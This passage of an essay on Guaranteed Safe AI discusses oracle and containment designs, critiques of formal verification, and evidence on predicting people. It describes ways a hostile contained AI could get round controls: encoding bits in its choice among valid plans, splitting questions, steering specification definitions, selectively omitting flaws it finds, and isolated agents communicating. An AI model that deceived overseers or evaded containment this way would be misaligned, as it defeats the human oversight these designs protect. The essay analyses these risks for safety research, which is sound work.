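Later designs replace the reader with software. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) links oracles to theorem provers, and describes reliable oracles for a single domain, such as mathematics, as an important goal in safe oracle design. In the strictest version, people choose a theorem in advance and the AI sends a proof to a checker. The checker outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if not, and nobody sees the proof. As long as the checker works, a 1 means the theorem follows from the axioms, whatever the AI was trying to achieve.

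A common example was the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved. The usual objection is that researchers rarely know which theorem they need. Much of their work is finding the right statement to prove, and if the AI is allowed to suggest statements, people are reading its ideas again.

A physical controller allows more. The AI sends only set-points, which are target values for machines to maintain, such as a valve's position or a furnace's temperature. A gatekeeper checks each one and the equipment carries it out. The closed-loop systems in Ammann's current thesis come close to this, although Ammann doesn't propose them as a way of keeping AI away from people. Ammann contrasts them with "certified decision-support", such as a planning tool whose recommendations come with guarantees. The mathematics behind the two can be the same, but somebody has to read a recommendation and decide what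 to do about it.

People do read the output in the last design, but only if a checker has a proof that the answer is both correct and unique. Let $\varphi(x)$ mean that $x$ solves the task and meets the safety specification. The checker releases $x$ only with a proof of

$$\varphi(x)\ \wedge\ \forall y\,\big(\varphi(y) \Rightarrow y = x\big).$$

Suppose an AI is asked to list the prime factors of 8,633 in ascending order. The only correct answer is 89 and 97, so a hostile AI can't choose among correct answers to influence the reader. It can only give that answer or decline. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit, which is why Ammann says that proofs of correctness and uniqueness limit a contained AI's influence to one bit. The proof must stay with the checker, because a true statement usually has many proofs and the AI could choose among them.

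*What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, a 2010 post by Paul Christiano, describes an early version of this idea. It imagines a hostile genie behind a filter that reports only whether the genie has found a valid solution. For long solutions, the questioner would add constraints until only one valid solution remained, and the filter would then let the whole message through. The scheme relied on the genie caring more about its own reward or punishment than about harming people. Commenters disputed that assumption, and Christiano later added that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

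That failure matters less for Ammann's version. If an AI behind a uniqueness check refuses to cooperate, people get no answer rather than a different one. But anyone who relies on the AI to answer whenever it can is again assuming something about its motives.

### How much a choice can convey

Most practical tasks have more than one acceptable answer. Suppose 1,024 delivery plans all meet a hospital's safety specification and the AI must pick one. Since $1{,}024 = 2^{10}$, the choice can convey up to 10 bits to whoever sees it. More generally, if the AI picks plan $i$ with probability $p_i$ from $N$ plans, the choice conveys on average at most its entropy,

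$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log_2 p_i \ \le\ \log_2 N,$$

and this reaches $\log_2 N$ only when all the plans are equally likely.

The hospital could ask for the cheapest valid plan, with ties broken alphabetically, so that only one plan qualifies. But the AI must prove that every other plan is worse or invalid, which is much harder than proving that one plan is safe. A computer can check all of the roughly 3.6 million orders in which a van can visit ten stops. With twenty stops there are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orders, too many to check one by one, so the proof has to rule out large groups of routes at once.

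Where uniqueness is too difficult, Ammann would accept an upper bound on the entropy of the choice. For example, the hospital might accept any of the eight cheapest plans, although someone would still have to prove that a plan is among the eight. The table shows the effect of each rule and how the bits add up if the AI submits a new plan every hour.

| What the gate accepts | Possible outputs | Maximum per plan | Maximum per year |
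|---|---|---|---|
| Any of 1,024 valid plans | 1,024 | 10 bits | 87,600 bits |
| Any of the eight cheapest | 8 | 3 bits | 26,280 bits |
| The single cheapest, or no plan | 2 | 1 bit | 8,760 bits |

At eight bits a character, 87,600 bits is about 1,800 words of English, so a cap on each decision does not cap the system as a whole. The plans would deliver that much text only if somebody read them as a message.

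A cap on average entropy can also leave the AI a wide choice of rare outputs. If the AI picks the same plan 99% of the time and otherwise picks at random from the other 1,023, the entropy is only about 0.18 bits. That is well below a cap of one bit, yet in one case out of a hundred the AI has almost its full range of choice. Limiting the number of permitted outputs is safer for rare but serious harms.

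Armstrong and O'Rourke show that splitting up a question can defeat such a limit. Suppose designers are confident that any message of up to five bits is harmless, but want the answer to a question with 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. Each oracle has 32 possible messages, each harmless alone, but together they can produce 1,024 pairs, which nobody has checked. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow the split only if people can verify and reward the first half before they ask for the second.

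Counting the bits in an answer also doesn't measure how much harm the answer can do. "Is this bank solvent?" has two possible answers, and a truthful "no" could start a run. Requiring a unique answer would stop the AI from choosing the most alarming of many true statements about the bank, but it would not make the one permitted statement safe to publish. The people who wrote the question have to judge whether publishing the answer is safe, so they need some idea of how depositors will react.

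### Evidence on persuasion

The case for not letting people talk to an AI directly is strongest if the AI can influence them in ways that a safety engineer can't bound. Ammann describes GSAI as intended for systems that may be unsafe to talk to directly, because they might model human psychology well enough to exploit it. Recent experiments give some idea of how much AI can already influence people.

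Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive in conversation than debate champions. In their last study, AI and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm asked people to give real money to Save the Children, and the AI was nearly three times as effective.

The donations make this more relevant to safety than a survey of opinions, because a verifier needs to know what people do after a conversation, not only what they say they believe. But an engineer can't work out from a threefold advantage how likely any one person is to act. Many people are also already half inclined to give to a well-known children's charity, and they would probably be more resistant to a request to do something harmful.

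Persuasion is probably not the most common way for advice to cause harm. Someone who asks a chatbot whether it's safe to miss a dose of medicine may simply trust the answer without needing to be persuaded. That risk depends on how often the advice is wrong and how often people follow it, and an experiment on donations can't measure either. Keeping AI outputs away from people would remove the risk whatever its size, which appeals to someone who wants a proof and has no good estimate of the risk.

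### People still react to physical actions

An AI that sends no messages can still influence people. Waymo's automated cars don't talk to nearby drivers, but the cut-in data showed that those drivers treat them differently from other cars.

The same can happen with machines that nobody thinks of as communicating. Suppose an AI controls a city's traffic lights and its only output is the number of seconds each light stays green. It gives a main road longer green phases, and the traffic there speeds up. Within a week, drivers from other parts of the city switch to that road, and some cut through a side street past a school to reach it. A world model that treats traffic as a fixed flow of cars would miss the danger to the children.

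Actions convey information especially easily in markets. An AI that manages a hospital's stock might send only orders to a wholesaler's computer. If it suddenly doubles its order for an antibiotic, the wholesaler's staff may suspect a shortage and raise the price, and other hospitals may then order early to be safe. The AI has spread a rumour of a shortage without using language, and the early orders could cause a real one. Electricity prices can also convey information about a grid controller's actions.

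The factor that dropped out of the formula at the start therefore comes back, with an action in place of the text and an onlooker in place of the reader. It should usually be easier to handle in this form. A sentence can be about anything, and a reader can draw almost any conclusion from it, but a longer green light mainly affects when and where people drive. A modeller can set limits on those effects using traffic counts and road capacity. A guarantee that allows for any reaction within those limits might therefore still be useful.

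Physical controllers also show why the two kinds of restriction differ. A valve with 1,024 positions that an AI can reset every minute has a capacity of 14,400 bits a day, far more than a system that may give one unique answer. Its safety comes from the expectation that nobody will look to the valve for guidance and that the valve is the only thing the AI can reach, not from limited information. Developers can't take the second condition for granted. In an investigation published in August 2026, METR found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other during an evaluation that July.

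### Advice and human approval

Preventing an AI from communicating in language also rules out work meant to inform people. A doctor wants a diagnosis and a minister wants to know what a tax would do, and neither can use a set-point for a control system. This restriction gives up a large part of the value of AI, and it also has a safety drawback.

An AI that manages insulin for people with diabetes could control a pump directly or advise a nurse who sets the dose. If it controls the pump, the verifier needs a model of the body and the pump, and perhaps of when patients eat. If it advises a nurse, the verifier also needs a model of how nurses take advice. Direct control is easier to prove safe, but a nurse might notice that a patient is too ill to eat lunch. Many safety rules require a person to approve important actions, and that person has to read the AI's output first. In such cases, keeping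 AI outputs away from people means giving up a safeguard that many would regard as essential.

The uniqueness check is a compromise. The AI submits a plan, the checker confirms that it is the only one that qualifies, and a person then approves or rejects it. But someone who knows only that the plan has passed can't add much to the checker's verdict, and someone who reads the AI's own explanation could again be persuaded by the AI. Ordinary software could write the explanation instead, by filling a fixed template with figures from the world model, such as the expected cost and the worst delay. The AI could then influence the reader only through its choice of plan. This seems workable for a delivery schedule but would be much harder for a diagnosis, where the doctor may need to ask why the AI has ruled out another disease.

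### The assistants that help write the model

The one-bit argument assumes that people have written the world model and the specification themselves, but under ARIA's approach AI would help them. In Dalrymple's 2024 thesis, AI "copilots" at or near human level develop the models with experts in each field, who supervise the copilots through specially designed interfaces. The AI that finally runs the power grid might never communicate with people, but the experts who define what counts as safe would have worked closely with related AI systems.

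In Ammann's thesis, these assistants would also help people put their goals and unwritten knowledge into words, and move between informal intentions and formal statements. They would point out edge cases and hidden assumptions to auditors. Other tools would direct people's attention to the parts of a fast-moving project that need it most, so a small team could supervise a much larger number of AI agents. These assistants and tools all work by influencing what people believe about the model.

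This weakens the guarantee before the checker runs. Suppose an assistant suggests one of 1,024 reasonable definitions of an "unacceptable delay" for the hospital's deliveries, and a busy expert accepts it. That suggestion can convey up to 10 bits, just as the choice of plan could. The checker may later confirm that exactly one plan meets the definition, but a different definition might have led to a different plan, so the AI can still influence the plan through the definition it suggests.

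People can check some of the assistants' work without trusting them. If an assistant claims that a specification permits a delivery of spoiled vaccine, it can show the sequence of events, and an engineer or a simple program can confirm that the rules allow it. A malicious assistant gains little by presenting a real counterexample, but it can leave others out. If it finds fifty flaws and reports forty-nine, every report will be correct, and the experts may feel more confident than they should. Using several assistants from different developers would reduce this risk if they didn't share the same blind spots. Having experts write part of the specification before they see any suggestions would also help.

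In answering critics of GSAI, Ammann has argued against fully automating the writing of world models, because the AI could then introduce mistakes or deliberate deception into them. The alternative is to train narrow systems that are very good at the modelling language and to keep the finished models open to human audit. A narrow assistant would probably be less able to manipulate an expert than a general chatbot would, but an assistant that helps people express their goals can't be very narrow, because it has to understand what they mean.

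The 2026 thesis treats the matter as unsettled. It assumes that AI agents can greatly speed up formal modelling "without needing to be blindly trusted", but says how much they help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. ARIA therefore continues to monitor whether alignment methods keep working as AI becomes more capable, and whether frontier models are likely to remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

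## The view that useful guarantees about people are out of reach

Some critics doubt that any of these designs can produce a guarantee about people that is both true and useful. Ammann answered them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) and named two critiques as the most substantive. One is *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing tool Hypothesis. The other is Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Both also criticise a bolder paper, Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023), which presents mathematical proof as the only way to guarantee safe, controlled AGI.

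Both critics see a use for formal verification, which means proving that a program meets its specification. Hatfield-Dodds wants it to be one part of safety research, and Dickson expects it to help make self-driving cars safer. But they object to extending proofs about software to proofs about what happens in the world.

### Moving the problem into the model

Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes the properties people want from the specification, the program that implements it, and reality. For a machine that dispenses tablets in a hospital, the property might be that no patient gets a double dose. The specification might be that the drawer opens once every eight hours, and a proof can show that the program obeys it. But if a nurse thinks the drawer has jammed and fetches a second tablet from the cupboard, the patient may get a double dose even though the proof is correct.

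Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not cause its Mars landing software to fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate from roughly 50% to 40%, and the proof doesn't cover the remaining risk.

Hatfield-Dodds thinks GSAI leaves this problem unsolved and has "just moved it around a bit", because somebody now has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers did threat modelling directly, by listing what could go wrong and asking in each case why it would or wouldn't. A supporter of GSAI who commented on Ammann's post partly agrees. The supporter argues that the proofs confine any error to the gap between the model and the world or the gap between the specification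 and what people want. The supporter thinks narrowing these gaps will be easier than solving the open problems of other safety research, but concedes that "guaranteed safe" may be a misnomer.

In his own comment on the post, Hatfield-Dodds complains more sharply that advocates describe well-understood, closed domains when they discuss whether GSAI is feasible, but argue that it is important because current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. He concedes that different people often make the two arguments. The two can be consistent, as they are for Ammann, who would apply GSAI to AI that may be too manipulative to talk to, containing it and using it for tasks such as managing a grid. But this would not protect users of an equally manipulative chatbot sold by another company.

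In the same comment, Hatfield-Dodds calls the idea that non-vacuous sound overapproximations are feasible "risible". That is too strong for some physical systems. A car that allows for the car ahead stopping dead can still use a road, though it must leave longer gaps. He also writes that runtime monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This seems mistaken, because a GSAI proof holds only while the world behaves as the model allows, and the monitor checks that condition. Finally, he calls GSAI "vaporware", a product that people announce but never deliver. He asked for a demonstration, and had already bet money that there wouldn't be one.

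### The bet on an unpickable lock

The bet concerns a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it, one of fourteen projects in Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024). Hatfield-Dodds put up $10,000 and one of the paper's co-authors put up $1,000. The design must allow at least a thousand different secure keys. Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has verified such a design and made at least three copies of the lock. He also wins if an expert with access to the design picks the lock by the end of 2027.

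While they were settling the terms, another forum user asked what would count as picking the lock. The user assumed that an unusual device would count, but not a robot arm that took the key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. That exclusion is sensible for a bet, but it removes the most obvious human weakness of a lock, which is that somebody has to look after the key. A lock that survived the challenge would be good evidence that proofs can describe metal parts well enough to resist an attacker, but little evidence about whether anyone can model the person with the key.

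### Society is too complex to compute

Critics make several claims against modelling people, which are easy to confuse but would undermine different designs. Society may be too complex to compute or too hard to measure. It may change in response to being modelled. People may also never agree on what counts as harm.

Dickson argues that to predict precisely how a new virus will affect somebody, scientists would have to simulate the virus and the whole body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation looks even harder to model. A user may post a chatbot's answer online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the modeller can't tell whose minds to include.

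Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is right whether the temperature is 20 or 49, and that may be enough for a safety proof. For viruses, Ammann suggests checking whether any viral protein could get the virus into a human cell by interacting with the proteins on the cell's surface. If none can, the virus cannot infect anyone, and this can be established without simulating a human body. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

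Hatfield-Dodds said that a machine able to prove each DNA sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that the machine only has to refuse any sequence that is not on a list approved by, for example, a biosafety board.

Both replies depend on a describable bottleneck. The virus has to enter a cell, and the machine has to receive a sequence. Messages have no comparable bottleneck, because people can take in almost any sentence, and its effect depends on what they already believe. A board could approve a list of sentences, but "yes, that's fine" is harmless in answer to one question and may be fatal in answer to another. The board would have to approve each answer together with the question and the reader's circumstances, which would require the model of readers that the list was meant to replace.

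A commenter named Fabien had raised a related problem in response to the 2023 explanation of the Open Agency Architecture. Fabien asked for a very modest guarantee, that a screen would correctly show which program a computer was running. An AI could break this guarantee by exploiting a flaw in the computer that nobody else knew about, so Fabien asked whether the world model would have to contain every such flaw. Another commenter answered that a cautious model could reject any action it couldn't show to be safe. But Fabien considered computers the easy case, and could not see how to begin proving that a statement doesn't persuade people "in ways they would not have approved of beforehand".

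In a forum discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, a sceptic wrote that caution gains little, because a model that can't tell flawed code from safe code will reject all code, and one that can is probably almost as intelligent as the AI it guards against. A defender answered that the model only has to predict the variables in the specification. Cryptographers can prove a protocol unbreakable, under stated assumptions, without predicting the people who use it. The sceptic objected that the variables in a specification can depend on almost anything else in the world.

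Which of them is right depends on how the system is built. For example, suppose a bank's customers have deposited £1 billion. If the bank keeps all of it in cash, its ability to pay can be proved without predicting whether customers will panic, because they cannot withdraw more than they have deposited. If it keeps £100 million and lends the rest, the proof has to show that customers won't ask for more than a tenth of their money at once, which depends on rumours, the news and what other customers do. Withdrawals cannot exceed £1 billion in either case, but that limit is enough to prove the bank can pay only if it keeps all the deposits in cash.

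If society is too complex to compute, a society-wide model is out of reach, and so is a guarantee for the bank that lends. This objection does not apply to designs that can withstand whatever people do. Not everyone thinks physics is easier to model than society, either. A commenter on the 2023 explanation, who had years of experience in quantum chemistry, thought the plan's physical simulations were nowhere near possible but expected some progress on the social and economic side.

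### A limit in bits

Another commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Someone else attempted an answer, starting from Ammann's proposed limit of one bit per use for a contained AI. The suggestion was to assume that people are safe from any manipulation of fewer than $N$ bits, and to let them use the AI no more than $N$ times. The limit $N$ would have to depend on time, since a thousand hostile bits in a minute are more dangerous than a thousand spread over a year. Designers would also have to stop the AI from sending extra information through the time it takes to answer or the power it uses.

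The commenter admits that nobody knows a good value for $N$. Finding one by experiment would be very hard. Ten yes-or-no answers can come in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations. To be 95% confident that one combination harms fewer than one person in 10,000, researchers would have to try it on about 30,000 people without harming any of them, because

$$\left(1 - 10^{-4}\right)^{30{,}000} \approx 0.05.$$

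Testing every combination separately would take about 31 million people for ten questions and 31 billion for twenty, and the result would apply only to the questions the researchers had used.

The designers could instead pick a small $N$ and hope it is small enough. This would usefully limit how much a hostile AI could choose to tell people, but it would not make true answers harmless. The commenter's proposal limits the AI's freedom but leaves the question of how people would respond almost as open as before.

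### Society is too hard to measure

Even a good model needs data about the situation it starts from. Dickson points out that Google scientists spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of a whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes, and it would be out of date as soon as the person learned something new.

Ammann answers that only a model that predicts exactly what will happen needs complete data. A model that works with probabilities or ranges can start from rough measurements. This is a good reply for much of human behaviour, since a baker can forecast tomorrow's demand for bread without complete data about any customer.

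Useful guarantees are harder to give when the specification protects each person. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether missing a tablet matters, but doesn't mention that the tablet is for epilepsy, where a missed dose can cause a seizure. The chatbot can ask what the tablet is for, but the person may misremember or prefer not to say. A cautious verifier has to assume the worst about every relevant fact that is missing, so it will block nearly every reassuring answer, including the correct ones. An engineer who lacks data about a power station can often install another sensor.

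Missing data threaten guarantees about individuals even when the AI has a narrow job, such as answering questions about medicines. They are a smaller problem for specifications about total demand or the temperature of a pipe. Specifications about society as a whole fall somewhere between, because governments regularly measure prices and employment but can measure people's trust in a bank or a court only through surveys.

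### Society changes when someone models it

People may change their behaviour when they learn of a guarantee about them, whereas a bridge does not behave differently because an engineer has certified it. This objection separates people from bridges more clearly than the others do, but neither Hatfield-Dodds nor Dickson develops it.

Suppose a city wants to certify its automated buses. Records show that pedestrians force the buses to brake hard ten times a day, and each hard stop has a one-in-100,000 chance of injuring a passenger. The expected number of such injuries is then

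$$10 \times 365 \times 10^{-5} = 0.0365 \text{ a year},$$

which is below the city's limit of 0.05. The city announces that its buses will always stop for pedestrians. People start to step out more confidently, the hard stops rise to a hundred a day, and the expected number of injuries reaches 0.365. The original calculation was correct, but publishing the result made one of its assumptions false.

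A modeller can deal with this in three ways. The proof can cover any number of hard stops, but the buses would then have to run more slowly. A monitor can count hard stops and alert the city when they exceed ten a day. Or the model can include people's reactions to the certificate, much as Bengio's Predictor would include reactions to its own forecasts. This last option requires a theory of how people respond to news, which is harder to get than last year's count of hard stops.

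The objection defeats proofs that rely on habits measured before anyone knew about the proof. It doesn't affect Dalrymple's verified firewall, whose proof assumes nothing about what people do. It affects traffic to some degree and financial markets a great deal, because traders look for patterns that other people rely on. A society-wide model would have to account for people's reactions to proofs almost everywhere.

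### Nobody agrees on what harm is

Dickson observes that a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context, and asks whether a specification should then count it as misinformation. Hatfield-Dodds, in a comment on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post, argues that safety belongs to a whole system, including the people and institutions around it. He asks readers to write a world model and a safety specification for a biology laboratory that block unsafe outcomes but not Kevin Esvelt's research. Esvelt works on ways to spread engineered genes through wild populations, so the task requires a rule that separates dangerous biology from valuable biology that can look much like it.

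According to Ammann, GSAI can usually avoid a general definition of harm. Engineers would list the states a system must not enter and specify its task separately. For a vaccine delivery, the task is to reach the clinic, and the forbidden states include any in which the vaccine is above 8°C. People with very different ideas of harm can accept that rule. They could probably also agree to forbid some large social disasters, such as famine, so disagreement about harm does not by itself make a society-wide specification impossible. But a model must be able to represent each forbidden state, and somebody must be able to check for it, which makes it much harder to forbid misleading people than to set a temperature limit.

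Another commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post doubted that anyone could formalise social systems and the properties people want from them, given the present state of philosophy. The commenter had worked in cryptography, where defining seemingly much simpler concepts took decades. Omohundro replied that society could start with precise rules for mechanisms such as prediction markets and quadratic voting.

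In quadratic voting, casting n votes costs n² credits, so ten votes cost 100 credits. Developers can prove that the software always charges the right price. But someone who casts one vote and persuades nine other people to cast one each on their behalf gets ten votes for ten credits in total. The rule then fails to make influence expensive, even though every charge is correct. The commenter considered proofs about the mechanism a much lower ambition than making society safe. Omohundro agreed that they were only a first stage, which more advanced protections would need.

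A better world model would do less to answer this objection than any of the others, because this one concerns the specification. The objection defeats any design whose specification depends on a disputed word, whether the design covers a whole society or one chatbot, but it has little force where people can agree on a measurable limit.

### Assumptions that people can audit

Dickson accuses GSAI's advocates of promising failure rates of 0%. Ammann denies this and describes several kinds of proof. Some show that an event can never happen, such as two parts of a machine running at the same time. Others set an upper limit on a probability, such as a 1% chance of overheating. The weakest show only that an estimate will approach a correct limit as the computer keeps calculating, so the figure at any given moment may still be wrong. This answers the charge about 0%, but proving that at most 1%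 of readers will misunderstand some advice still requires a model of readers.

Ammann also repeats the argument that every method for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world. This is true, but some assumptions are more doubtful than others. If 30,000 people use a chatbot in a trial and none comes to harm, the developer still has to assume that later users and their questions will be similar. A world model based on data from the same people relies on that assumption too, and also on a theory of why people behave as they do. The theory used to design a bridge is so well tested that it is better evidence than another trial. For people who take advice from a chatbot, the trial may be better evidence than the theory, though it can't rule out an AI that behaves well only during the trial.

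The reply that explicit assumptions can be audited seems stronger. An auditor who reads "at most 5% of readers will stop taking their tablets" can ask where the figure came from, and a patients' group can refuse to accept it. Nobody can do this with an assumption that is implicit in a neural network. But reading the assumption doesn't show whether it is true. An auditor can check an assumption about steel by sending a sample to a laboratory, but somebody has to observe readers to check the 5% figure, so the audit depends on the kind of testing that GSAI was supposed to improve on.

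Omissions from a model are harder to find than wrong figures. Ammann quotes the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, who argues that nobody can prove safety in an open world because the proof would need a perfect account of what its makers don't know. Ammann would use AI assistants to search for gaps. They should help with situations the modelling language can already describe, but they are less likely to reveal a social mechanism that the model has no variables for, such as the chance that police record a crime.

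### What AI proof-writing has changed

When the critics wrote, proofs were scarce because they took so much expert labour. Ammann cited progress on miniF2F, a benchmark of mathematical problems, where AI's success rate had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. Progress has since been much faster. In late 2025, Tegmark reported in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that success at verifying programs automatically had risen from 68% to 96% in one year. AI that had to write the program as well as the proof succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and 27% in Lean, which mathematicians use. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified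 it as correct the day after its release in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Any objection that large proofs would take too much human labour is now out of date, but Dickson did not rely on it. In the 2024 essay, Dickson granted that AI would probably help with proofs and saw models and specifications as the main difficulty. Dickson expected major help with those to come only from superintelligence, and therefore too late.

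Part of the reasoning behind that forecast now looks weak. Dickson argued that AI at the level of human experts would merely add more experts to problems that had already absorbed millions of hours of expert work. But experts had also worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years before Alpöge proved it with Claude. AI may well speed up modelling too, but a theory about people needs evidence from people, whereas an AI can test a step in a proof using only a computer. To learn how families behave when schools close, researchers need schools that have closed, and they may have to wait for the next epidemic to find out whether families still behave that way.

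Nobody has also been able to specify "this advice harms nobody" as precisely as a mathematical conjecture. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is the claim that every non-trivial zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part ½. Mathematicians agree on what that means even though nobody has proved it, so if a computer checked a proof, they could trust the result without reading every line.

Nor does a faster prover change the chance that the world model is wrong.

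Now that proofs take less effort to produce, the charge of vaporware is easier to test. In early 2025 a commenter on Ammann's post called the charge unfair, because the GSAI paper was less than a year old and researchers were deliberately waiting for better AI tools. Those tools are now available, two and a half years after the paper, but ARIA has still not reported a working gatekeeper for a physical or social system. ARIA's move towards cybersecurity is one likely reason, so the absence is only weak evidence for the critics. That evidence would be stronger if a well-funded team used the new provers on a problem such as hospital admissions and still couldn't produce a guarantee that the hospital's staff found useful.

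## How well can people and societies be predicted?

All five views depend on how well anyone can predict what people will do, but forecasters and safety engineers need different things from a prediction. Suppose an ambulance service forecasts its daily calls. The forecast is off by 2% on 364 days of the year, but on the other day a river floods and the service gets four times as many calls as predicted. The average error is about 2.8%, which is excellent for planning shifts, but a guarantee that every caller gets an ambulance would have to cover the day of the flood.

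Let $Y$ be the number of calls, $f(x)$ the forecast in situation $x$, and $u(x)$ an upper limit. A forecaster wants the average error $\mathbb{E}\,|Y-f(X)|$ to be small. A safety engineer wants

$$P(Y>u(x)\mid x,\pi)\le\delta \quad\text{for every situation } x \text{ and every policy } \pi \text{ that the specification covers.}$$

The average gives little weight to rare situations, and it says nothing about policies that nobody has tried. The engineer's condition includes both.

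An AI that searches for good plans can turn a small average error into a large one. Suppose a model of shoppers is right about 990 advertising plans out of 1,000 but rates the other ten far too highly. Someone who picks a plan at random has a 1% chance of picking one of those ten, but an AI that picks the plan with the highest rating will almost certainly pick one of them.

If later cases are drawn at random from the same pool as the tests, statisticians can bound the failure rate without a theory, so Worden's objection to trusting tests without one is too strong in that situation. But a new AI can itself change which cases come up, and the bound may then not hold.

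### Individual lives

The best-known test of predicting people's lives is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used data from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), researchers had interviewed more than 4,200 families six times over 15 years. The challenge's 160 teams used data from birth to age nine to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and whether the household lacked basic necessities.

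The organisers scored predictions with

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the real outcome, $\hat y_i$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the average in the training data. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that predicts the average for everyone scores 0. For grades, the best score was 0.19. Because $\sqrt{1-0.19}=0.9$, the typical error was only 10% smaller than if the team had predicted the same average grade for every child.

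The best models did only slightly better than a simple regression with four expert-chosen variables. Salganik and colleagues found that prediction error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, reports that the predictions also bunched near the average. The models therefore failed to identify the children who did unusually badly, whom a safety specification would be meant to protect.

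To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose children's grades had surprised the best model. They split the expected error into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(X)-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X])^2\big]}_{\text{learning error}}.$$

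Irreducible error arises because children with identical records still get different grades. The model predicted that a boy called Charles would average 3.15 out of 4, but he reported 1.75. That term he had attended an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. Another child's father had died. Both events happened after the last data the teams could use, so even a better algorithm could not have taken them into account.

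Learning error arises because a model has too few cases to estimate the average outcome for each kind of child. The teams had 12,942 variables for each child but only 2,121 children to learn from. Even if every variable were a yes-or-no answer, there would be $2^{12{,}942}$ possible records, far more than the people who have ever lived. Adding variables can reduce the irreducible error but may increase the learning error. Lundberg and colleagues expect better predictions over very short periods, or when an outcome closely follows its own past value. They note that researchers can estimate a group's average well even when its members vary widely.

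Grades might be unusually hard to predict, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used up to 15,160 models to predict each of 484 outcomes from the same study. The median $R^2$ was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. Some outcomes, such as household income, were much more predictable, with an $R^2$ of 0.53 for income. But a regression on a single variable predicted income equally well, and across all outcomes the median advantage over such a regression was 0.01. Cantrell and colleagues point out that prediction would probably be harder in real use, because their training and test data came from children of the same age at the same time, whereas a deployed model has to predict a later period.

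More data may not help much either. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch competition to predict who would have a child within three years. Teams used a survey with outcomes for 1,382 people in one part and government records covering about six million people in another. Predictions were scored by F1, which combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted.

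| Model | Survey | Government records |
|---|---|---|
| Simple demographic regression, F1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Regression on stated intentions, F1 | 0.64 | Not available |
| Best model, F1 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| People who had a child that the best model found | 66% | 64% |
| Estimated ceiling, F1 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

The two columns aren't fully comparable because births were more common in the survey. But when the researchers tested both winning models on the same people, the one that used government records still did worse. Asking people whether they intended to have a child was more useful than millions of records. The ceiling comes from a simulation of chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception, so even a perfect model of intentions would make mistakes. With government records, performance hardly improved after 100,000 training cases. The five best models using these records all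 missed the same 21% of people who had a child, so a verifier couldn't remove those misses by having the models vote.

### Simulated people

Language models are trained on records of far more human behaviour than any survey contains, and they predict what people do in short laboratory experiments much better than those life-outcome models predict how people's lives turn out. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 on data from 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than ten million choices. They held back data from a tenth of the participants to test the resulting model, Centaur.

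The measure is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44 and specialised psychological models scored 0.56, which means that Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of 64% and the specialised models gave it 57%. Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments compared. It also did better on a familiar task with a new cover story and on one with a third option added. It was much worse at predicting people's answers to logical reasoning problems, which were not in its training data. It typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of only about 19%, though this was still higher than the 15% from Llama without the extra training.

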